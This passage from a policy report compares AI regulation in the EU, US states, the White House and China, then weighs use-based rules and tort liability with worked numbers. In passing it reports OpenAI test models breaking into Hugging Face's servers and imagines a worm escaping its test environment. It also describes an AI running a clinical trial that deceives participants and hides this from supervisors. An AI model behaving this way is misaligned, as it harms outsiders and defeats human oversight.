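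The duties can plausibly be read to cover the development of any model that a company eventually releases in the EU. Under that reading, a model used only within the company might fall outside the law. No court has settled the question, and it will matter more if developers don't release their strongest models.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

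A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for such dangers, what it does about them and how it decides whether to release a model. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. The law does not specify which tests to run or how safe the model must be, so a company could comply by faithfully following a weak framework, though journalists, customers and investors could see how weak it was. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

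SB 53 is clearer than the EU Act about unreleased models. It requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrower than the EU Code's, and most of the events in it involve death, injury or a catastrophe. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might not count, whereas the EU Code specifically includes serious cyberattacks.

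New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers. Its main duties require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and violators face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

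Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state requires, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). An audit can show whether a company follows its framework, but because audits are annual and developers now release models every few weeks, an audit will often come after the models it examines have been released. 虎嗅网 notes that the Illinois law also covers the development of models, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin when a company deploys a model.

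### The White House order and accord

Congress has passed no equivalent law, and the federal government has relied on presidential orders and agreements with companies. President Trump signed an executive order on pre-release testing on 2 June 2026. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, so it can impose duties on a private company only where an existing law gives the government that power. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used a law on defence production to make developers report their safety tests. A new president can revoke such an order immediately, as Trump did with Biden's on his first day back in office in January 2025.

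The government can also act against a particular model after release, as it did in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5.

On 29 September 2026, companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors should therefore be in place a month before the standards. Until the standards appear, it is hard to tell whether an audit could delay a release or would only describe how the company is organised. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that breaks them risks its reputation and its relations with the government more than a fine.

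Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create a permanent regulator, the AI Safety Board, in the Department of Commerce, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Penalties could reach $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a violation that lasted a year.

### China's review before public launch

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in effect since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots, the company must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company sends its documents and test results to the provincial office, and officials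 may test the model themselves. In practice the filing works as a permit, because the service can launch only once the regulator has accepted it. A firm that builds a product on a model that has already been filed usually goes through a simpler registration.

China's tests are much more specific than those in the EU or the US. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, lists 31 risks and sets pass marks. The company takes at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The 5% limit is sensible, because without it a model could pass the refusal test by refusing everything.

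Most of the 31 risks concern what the model says, such as political content that the government forbids, discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright infringement. Help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control get far less attention than in the EU Code. So China has the strongest control over release among these schemes, but its rules mainly address different dangers from the EU Code. China's rules also cover only services for the public. A company can use a model internally without filing it, and so can a hospital whose assistant serves only its own doctors.

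### Approval on the model of medicines

A drug company cannot sell a drug until a regulator agrees, based on trials in people, that it is safe and works for a particular illness. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an American agency with similar power over the most dangerous algorithms. *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023), a report for the British research organisation the Ada Lovelace Institute, drew lessons from drug regulation for large AI models.

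The main attraction of an approval system is that a model stays off the market until the agency decides, even if the agency is slow or unsure. This gives the developer a strong reason to provide good evidence. In the EU, by contrast, a developer can release its model unless the Commission acts, so a small, overworked AI Office means fewer checks. An approval agency also learns a lot from seeing every application, including those that fail.

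Deciding what to measure is much easier for a drug trial than for a safety test of a general-purpose AI model. A drug has a stated use, and researchers can compare patients who take it with patients who don't. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and experts do not agree on what result would prove it safe. An agency that had to approve models before release might approve them on weak evidence and give the public false confidence, or it might refuse almost all of them.

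Requiring approval before release could also cause long delays. The US drug regulator aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in about ten months. The best open-weight models are only six months to a year behind the best closed ones, so by the time a closed model passed a review of that length, people might be able to download a similar one from a country that doesn't require approval. A narrower scheme could avoid some of the delay by checking models only for a few severe dangers, with a deadline of weeks, but it would need far more expert staff than the AI Office has.

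In 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*. It would forbid developers to release an advanced model unless they took part in a government testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. However, the bill sets no general safety standard that a model would have to meet.

### How much each scheme requires before release

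The table separates what a developer must do before release from what it must disclose or report. The EU row shows what applies to a developer that follows the Code.

| Scheme and status in December 2026 | Before release | Does the developer need permission? | Disclosure and later duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code: enforceable since August 2026 | Test the model, usually with outside evaluators, and go ahead only if the developer finds the risks acceptable | No, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Model Report at release or up to 15 working days later; incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
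| California SB 53: in force | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Public report by release; incident reports within 15 days; regular summaries of internal risks |
| New York RAISE Act: from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | No | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315: from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | No | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
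| White House accord: voluntary | Set up a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December | No | Standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures: in force | Test the service against set pass marks and file the results | Yes, in practice, for most public chatbots | Remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Approval on the model of medicines: not law | Prove to an agency that the model is safe enough | Yes | Continued monitoring, with possible withdrawal |

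A model that sometimes confuses two drug names could probably be released under any of the schemes now in force. The American laws address catastrophes, and the EU's strictest duties address dangers specific to the most capable models. China's standard mentions accuracy in medical services, but a note-writing assistant that only a hospital's doctors use would not need to go through the review. Protection against that kind of mistake has to come from elsewhere, such as rules for the hospital and the firm that sold it the assistant.

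## The case for regulating how models are used

A model that confuses two drug names does no harm when someone uses it to write a crime novel, but the same mistake in a hospital record can kill a patient. People who want to regulate uses conclude that the risk lies in the use rather than the model. They would put most duties on the companies that build and run particular applications, because those companies know the setting and regulators of medicine, banking and employment already supervise many of them.

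### Why a general-purpose model is hard to test

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares general-purpose models with older "task-specific" AI, which makes one kind of prediction, such as which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days. The developer of such a tool trains it on some past patients' records, then tests it by comparing its predictions for other past patients with what happened to them. The test has an obvious target, it covers the kind of patient the tool will be used for, and other evaluators can repeat it.

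A general-purpose model learns by predicting words in text, so its developer has no list of correct outcomes for the work people will later give it. Evaluators instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that are not much like real work. Other companies then fine-tune the model, write their own instructions for it and connect it to other software, all of which can change how it behaves. Wang and colleagues conclude that tests of the model alone cannot reveal much about the harm a particular product will do.

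A model is much easier to test once somebody has chosen a use for it. Suppose the hospital's note-writing assistant confuses two similar drugs in one of every 200 notes that mention either one. If the software firm tests the assistant on 600 recorded consultations about those drugs, the firm has a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. The AI company could ask the same model 100,000 varied questions without asking about either drug.

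A law that targets the model must also rely almost entirely on technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues expect such rules to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and easy to get around. They cite EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed companies switched to causing random mutations with chemicals or radiation, which may be at least as risky. Lawmakers also make the opposite mistake of applying rules for task-specific tools to general-purpose models. A New Mexico bill would require companies to disclose the factors in the data that produced an output, which makes sense for a credit score but makes little sense for a chatbot's answer.

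This argument is weaker for dangers that experts can describe in advance, such as help with biological weapons, because evaluators can test a model for them before anyone builds a product with it.

### Why a model often cannot tell good uses from bad

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about deliberate misuse in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Their first example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. To reliably prevent the model from writing such emails, a developer would have to prevent it from writing any emails.

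Propaganda poses the same problem. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

They allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. At first they also included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but they changed their minds after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine who has consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to make models refuse to generate any nude images, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. So a safeguard can be worth having even when the model lacks context,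 as long as it doesn't block too many legitimate uses.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attacks arrive. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of known harmful links. A company that hosts a model can also review the hundreds of requests an account has made, which reveal more about the user's intentions than any single request. Narayanan and Kapoor would still have outsiders test models by acting as attackers, mainly to warn defenders of what real attackers will soon be able to do.

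Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), developed this into a broader policy of resilience, in which society prepares to withstand and recover from harms it cannot predict in detail. Their suggestions include stronger cyber defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose trying to keep powerful models in a few hands, partly because that defence fails as soon as one such model becomes widely available.

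AI agents weaken part of the 2024 argument. An agent that researches a victim, writes a phishing email, builds a fake login page and collects the password has enough context to refuse, because it handles the whole attack. A criminal can still split the work between several accounts, or use an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

### Engler's proposal to hand over the model

A company can take responsibility for a use only if it knows enough about the model. While the EU was still drafting the AI Act, *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) proposed a way to ensure this. A developer selling its model for a high-risk use, such as hiring or medicine, would have to give the downstream firm the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. That firm would then take full responsibility for the product, and the regulator would deal with only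 one company. A firm that used the same model to recommend clothes would have no such duties.

If the software firm had the weights, it could test the model as much as it liked, examine its internals, remove parts and retrain it. Engler thought APIs were a poor substitute because they allow few changes and because developers charge by the amount of data, which discourages extensive testing. The cost of testing matters less now. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, running 10,000 consultations of 4,000 tokens each through a hosted model would cost $200. But the firm still can't look inside a hosted model to see why it confuses two drug names, and the developer may change the model after the firm tests it.

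Engler expected developers to resist, since they prefer to charge for continuing access and protect their intellectual property. Giving hundreds of small firms their own copies of a leading model would also give thieves hundreds of places to steal it from, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. A software firm can already get much of what Engler wanted by choosing an open-weight model, if a slightly less capable one will do.

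### The EU's rules for high-risk uses

The EU adopted a milder version of this idea in the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. The European Commission's examples include scoring exams, deciding who can get a loan and assisting in robotic surgery. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent check under other EU laws, such as a medical device.

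The company that puts a high-risk system on the market is its "provider". If the hospital's assistant were high-risk, the provider would be the software firm, even though another company trained the model. According to *Obligations for Providers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a guide to the Act by the law firm Steptoe, the provider must assess the risks of the intended use and of any misuse it can reasonably foresee. It must also use suitable data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, it must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider can do this check itself.

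The deployer also has duties under Article 26 of the AI Act. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and have people with the right training and authority oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they deploy most systems on the Annex III list. Recital 96, an explanatory passage in the Act, mentions healthcare as one such service.

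Most of these duties also apply before any harm occurs, although after the AI company has released its model. People who prefer to regulate uses therefore agree with supporters of model testing that someone should look for problems in advance, but they disagree about which company should do most of that work.

Article 25 covers companies that change what a system is for. If a hospital sets up a general chatbot to rank emergency patients by urgency, which is a high-risk use, the hospital becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then share its documentation and any known faults, and give the hospital enough technical access to test the system. This is much less than Engler wanted. The original provider can also avoid these duties by clearly prohibiting others from turning its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use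 might be enough, and a cautious company has good reason to add one.

A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it. The agreement must set out what information and technical access the provider will get. Makers of most free and open-source components are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not. This requirement could be hard to apply to open-weight models, because a firm can download one without contacting its developer.

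### Why the EU postponed them

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for the uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The EU gave two main reasons: the technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had finished only one standard, on quality management. Regulating uses has not been quick or easy in practice. Part of the difficulty may be that the high-risk rules are quite general, since the same requirements have to work for both exam scoring and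 surgery.

The Omnibus also clarifies an exemption for older products. A firm that has lawfully sold one copy of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. This gives firms a reason to launch early and then avoid significant changes, including some that would make the product safer. But firms that build on general-purpose models may struggle to keep a design unchanged for long, because developers often replace those models.

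Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the postponement for the opposite reason. Raposo thinks the EU requires too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus has delayed the requirements without fixing this.

The Omnibus gives more responsibility to sector-specific law. It moves AI in machinery from the AI Act's main requirements to the EU's machinery rules. The Commission must also specify where the Act's requirements can be relaxed because product law, such as medical device law, already gives equal protection.

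### Britain's reliance on sector regulators

Britain relies much more heavily on sector regulators. In its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields, and decided against a general AI law and a new AI regulator. The principles cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. The government argued that a chatbot that handles queries for an online clothes shop should not be subject to the same rules as a similar one that helps to diagnose patients.

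Under this approach, the medicines regulator supervises AI that counts as a medical device, and the financial regulator supervises banks' use of AI. These regulators already have inspectors and legal powers, and their staff know how patients and borrowers come to harm. They can also compare an AI product with the alternative, such as a tired doctor typing notes at the end of a shift.

The main weakness is that existing regulators leave gaps. No single British regulator is responsible for recruitment, for instance, and the five principles gave regulators no new powers. No sector regulator supervises the training of general-purpose models either. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models but delayed the bill.

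### What this means for the hospital's assistant

Whether the EU's high-risk rules cover the assistant depends largely on what the software firm says it is for. Annex III does not list note-writing. If the firm sells the assistant only for writing up consultations, it is probably not a medical device, so the high-risk duties would not apply. If the assistant also suggests diagnoses or doses, it probably is a medical device that needs an independent check, and the duties would apply from August 2028.

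The Omnibus makes the firm's description even more important. Under its recitals, AI has no "safety function" if its only purpose is to assist users or make a service more efficient. The legal definition of a safety component still includes any component whose failure endangers people's health, so a firm that builds note-writing into a medical device can't rely on the description alone. But a stand-alone assistant that is not a medical device could fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a wrong dose in a note it writes can hurt a patient as badly as a wrong dose it suggests.

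In Britain, NHS England classified these assistants differently. Its 2025 guidance treated a tool that only transcribes speech as probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation as probably a device. It also expected both the manufacturer and the hospital to follow NHS standards on clinical safety. Each must appoint a clinician responsible for safety and keep a log of possible hazards. The log would include the confusion of two drug names and a precaution against it, such as having the doctor compare each drug in the draft with the patient's prescriptions. NHS England knew how hospitals use the product, and it identified a risk that the EU's general definition could miss.

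### Repeated checks and limited access

Critics of this approach worry about duplicated work. If 2,000 hospitals each spent 100 hours testing whether the same model invents facts, they would spend 200,000 hours in total, mostly finding out the same thing. Supporters can reply that the software firm should do most of the checks, once for each product, as the EU rules require. Each hospital then needs to test only what is specific to it, such as the noise on its wards and the link to its record system.

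Many software firms would still be testing the same underlying model. The obvious solution is for the developer to test for general faults once and share the results, but accepting this means accepting that the developer should have some duties as well.

Many deployers also cannot inspect the models they use. They can still learn a lot about them, but they need information from the developer. A pharmacist can dispense a pill safely without analysing its chemistry, but relies on a manufacturer that had to test the drug and disclose its side effects. A small software firm may have little power to demand this kind of information from a large AI company. The AI Office may publish model contract terms to help, but companies will be free to ignore them. Wang and colleagues generally want to regulate uses, but they do not think this excuses the developers, because there are only a few of them, they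 control the core of the system, and everyone else depends on them.

### Harm with no deployer to regulate

Sector regulators supervise businesses, so they cannot supervise someone who uses a chatbot at home to harass a neighbour or plan a cyberattack. Engler calls these "proliferation harms" and admits that handing over models would do nothing to prevent them and would probably make them slightly worse. He would leave them to other measures, such as content moderation by online platforms. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on defences outside the model, but acknowledge that these place a great burden on the rest of society. They think that developers have a moral duty to share that burden, but that the law currently has no way to make them.

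The EU has now given providers a duty of this kind. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and whose providers have not taken reasonable precautions. These precautions can include training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and responding to reports of abuse. A provider can take them without knowing who its users are. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe argues for this sort of mixture, with some safeguards in the model and others in the product or its setting, and calls blanket statements that exclude either unhelpful.

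Catastrophic misuse is a harder case, because it may be too late to act once the harm has appeared. Wang and colleagues accept rules aimed at the technology if regulating uses is impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They compare this with nuclear safety and suggest that help with biological weapons may qualify. They would also strengthen other obstacles to an attack, such as controls on dangerous biological materials and laboratory security. These obstacles can still stop a novice who has good instructions, unless AI finds a way to make a weapon from uncontrolled materials.

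Regulating how models are used helps least when a model causes harm before anyone has put it to use. OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face, so there was no software firm or hospital using them on which to impose a duty. Stronger defences at Hugging Face, of the kind a resilience policy would promote, might have kept the models out, but only OpenAI could have contained them.

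## The case for making companies pay for harm

OpenAI had no customer to share the blame when its models broke into Hugging Face's servers, but a court could still make the company pay for any damage it had carelessly caused. Some writers want the threat of having to pay for harm to be the main way of controlling AI risk. Each company would choose its own precautions, so lawmakers would not have to list a model's dangers in advance or decide which uses are risky.

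Much of the necessary law already exists. Under tort law, someone who suffers harm can sue whoever caused it for compensation. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. American courts mostly use negligence and keep strict liability for a few activities, such as storing explosives, and for some faulty products.

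In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagined a model that makes a computer worm, which escapes the developer's test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law. Hugging Face has a less certain claim if the intruders damaged nothing, because tort law generally does not compensate a company that only had to spend money investigating an intrusion (Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*).

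### Why payment might work better than rules

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives the fullest defence of liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). A developer that releases a risky model earns the revenue, but strangers bear part of the risk. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to charge whoever creates it. Weil prefers to charge developers after harm occurs, because a court can then often trace the harm to a particular company.

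Companies know their own models better than regulators do. A regulator can require established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to invent better practices. Because the payment grows with the harm, a company with a safe model pays little or nothing.

*The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) adds that liability works even when people disagree about the danger. A legislature needs some agreement on how likely a catastrophe is before it can pass a strict and costly rule. A liability rule doesn't require that agreement, because companies will rarely have to pay if the optimists are right and will pay a lot if the pessimists are. Weil thinks liability matters most for people who have no dealings with the company. A dissatisfied customer can put pressure on the company by switching to another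 chatbot, but someone whose identity is stolen by an AI agent can't.

Letting each company act on its own estimate of the risk has a drawback. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that most underestimate the danger.

Other supporters of liability would use it to make companies correct errors quickly. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) argues that the draft EU AI Act's requirement for training data to be "free of errors and complete" is unrealistic. The paper would still ban a few uses outright, but for AI systems that companies keep updating, it would replace the complicated high-risk rules with a joint duty on developers and deployers to correct unlawful results quickly. Internet law has worked in a similar way since the 1990s, when lawmakers made hosting companies liable for illegal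 material only if they knew about it and left it up. The AI company could not use a contract to push the whole duty onto the hospital. Once someone reported that the hospital's assistant confuses two drug names, the company would have to help correct it, which would help later patients much more than the first one.

Dean Ball is warier of the courts. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball worries that judges will gradually extend liability until it stifles innovation, and compares jury awards to a casino. Ball proposes that AI companies and their business customers divide the risk by contract, with AI systems negotiating for both sides. An AI company might promise to cover millions of dollars of a florist's losses but offer a hospital much less. In return for taking part, AI companies would be immune from tort claims.

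The hospital's patient never signs such a contract. Ball suggests that contracts could provide for outsiders and that lawmakers could set minimum terms. The patient would depend heavily on those minimum terms, because neither company has much reason to protect someone outside the contract.

### What society would spend on care, and what a company would spend

Shavell's economic model shows when the threat of paying is enough. Let *x* be a company's spending on precautions, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm in money if the accident happens. The best level of spending for society is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

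*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

The company cares about its own costs. Let *q* be the chance that it has to pay after an accident, and *y* the most it is able to pay. It will try to minimise:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

The term min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of *h* and *y*. If the company will certainly have to pay and can afford to cover the full harm, the two totals are the same, and the company takes as much care as society would want. Otherwise it takes too little care.

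Suppose a $200 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $100 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, so the safeguard would be worth its cost to society. But a company that can pay at most $20 billion would reduce its expected liability by only 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million, so it would skip the safeguard. A company that could pay in full but has only a one-in-three chance of being held liable would also skip it, because its expected liability would fall by only about $167 million.

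The safeguard is worth buying only if *q* × min(*h*, *y*) is more than $40 billion. A company certain to be liable must be able to pay more than $40 billion, and a company that can pay the full $100 billion must face a more than 40% chance of being liable.

A regulator could order every company to install the safeguard, no matter how rich the company was or how good its lawyers were. But in Shavell's model, the regulator does not know how much harm each company could do, so it has to set one standard based on the average. That standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

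Shavell compares liability and regulation in a numerical example where accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. When each party had $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, liability alone worked better than regulation alone, and using both worked best. With both, the regulator could require each party to spend only $70 on care, compared with about $86 without liability, because most parties already spent more than $70 for fear of being sued. When each party had $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, regulation alone worked better than liability alone, and adding liability to the regulation made no difference. If these results carry over to AI, liability is a good reason for lighter safety rules only where it is strong.

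A companion article, Shavell (1984), *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a suit, and how much each approach costs to administer. The first factor mostly favours liability for AI because developers know their models best, although a government may know more about who is trying to build a biological weapon.

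Companies that cause harm may escape being sued, which is an argument for regulation. Someone whose bank password is stolen, for instance, may not know that AI was involved. Weil accepts that some harms, such as political disinformation, are outside tort law altogether.

Administrative costs are harder to judge. Liability costs nothing until someone is hurt, while a regulator has to spend money checking even careful companies. But lawsuits are expensive, and *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. A patient with a $5,000 injury will not spend $50,000 on a lawsuit, so a fault could cause small injuries to thousands of people without anyone suing.

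### Developers worth a trillion dollars

The largest developers can now pay much more than the company in the example. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. A company of that size could probably raise $100 billion, for instance by selling new shares. If it were certain to be liable, it would buy the safeguard.

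However, a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect, not the cash it has to pay claims. A disaster that drove away customers or led to a ban would reduce those profits just as the claims arrived. Many companies that fine-tune models or release open weights also have far less money than Anthropic.

Even a very rich company cannot pay for the worst harms. Ramakrishnan describes a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $5 trillion under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, the company loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. A company worth $1.75 trillion would have some reason to, but it would still ignore most of the extra $4 trillion in harm.

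Being rich also doesn't make a company more likely to be held liable. With a one-in-three chance of having to pay, even a trillion-dollar company would skip the safeguard. The usual remedy, which Shavell explains in the 2008 article, is to multiply the damages by 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance of having to pay. The company would then owe $300 billion for a $100 billion harm, and its expected payment would again match the harm. But this works only if the company can pay $300 billion, so its ability to pay matters more when damages are raised to correct for harms that are hard to trace.

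Liability may also make developers more reckless after a disaster. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer facing bankruptcy would take even bigger risks, because it would have little left to lose and a very profitable new model might save it.

### Whether a careful company should pay

Weil wants strict liability because courts usually take a narrow view of negligence. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to judge an AI company similarly, by whether it followed standard safety practices rather than whether it should have built such a model at all. If standard practices cannot make the model safe, the company could follow them, cause great harm and pay nothing.

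Ramakrishnan thinks this underestimates negligence law. A Pennsylvania court ruled in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI company claimed in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. The companies argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

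Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it does not account for benefits to outsiders. An open-weight model that finds security flaws may help a few criminals and many more defenders, but its developer would pay for the harm from the crimes and earn nothing from the better defences. Weil would reward developers for such benefits separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes.

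The two rules also have different effects on a company that could not pay for a disaster. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a company with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table add each programme's cost to the expected harm or the expected damages.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to the company under strict liability |
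|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the company chooses the basic one. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays no damages. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company's total cost for that programme falls to $50 million, less than the $60 million for the basic one. Negligence therefore produces a better result than strict liability in this case.

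Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but by these figures the incentive is too weak. If courts required that programme, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and it would do better to keep the basic programme and risk bankruptcy.

Despite their disagreement, Weil and Ramakrishnan both want to make it easier for victims to win lawsuits. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence when a model does something that would be a serious crime or wrong if a person did it, even if the victim has no other evidence of carelessness. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that goes further. A victim could recover from the developer without proving negligence if the model's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and no user or intermediary intended it or could reasonably have foreseen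 it.

### Charging for near misses

A company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe afterwards, so Weil would charge it for the risk while it still has money. A court would do this when the company causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. The 100 participants would split that amount as punitive damages, receiving an extra $20 million each.

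US courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour. They are also reluctant to award many times the compensation, and the award in this example is 200 times as large. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness but could not simply override a constitutional limit.

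The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. If the true chance was 0.02%, the award would be ten times too high. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate, and before the system has failed. That is a fair point, although a jury that has just seen a system fail may exaggerate how dangerous it was.

The method depends on dangerous systems causing small accidents before large ones. If only one in ten systems as risky as this one led to such a lawsuit, developers would pay an average of $200 million for a $2 billion risk, unless courts raised the awards tenfold. Weil concedes that the method works badly if these early accidents are unlikely. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have nothing to punish before the damage was done.

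### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A company that could pay only $20 billion might have to insure against the full $100 billion harm. A fair premium would be about $1 billion without the safeguard and $500 million with it. The company would save $500 million in premiums by spending $200 million on the safeguard, even though it could not pay the full damages itself.

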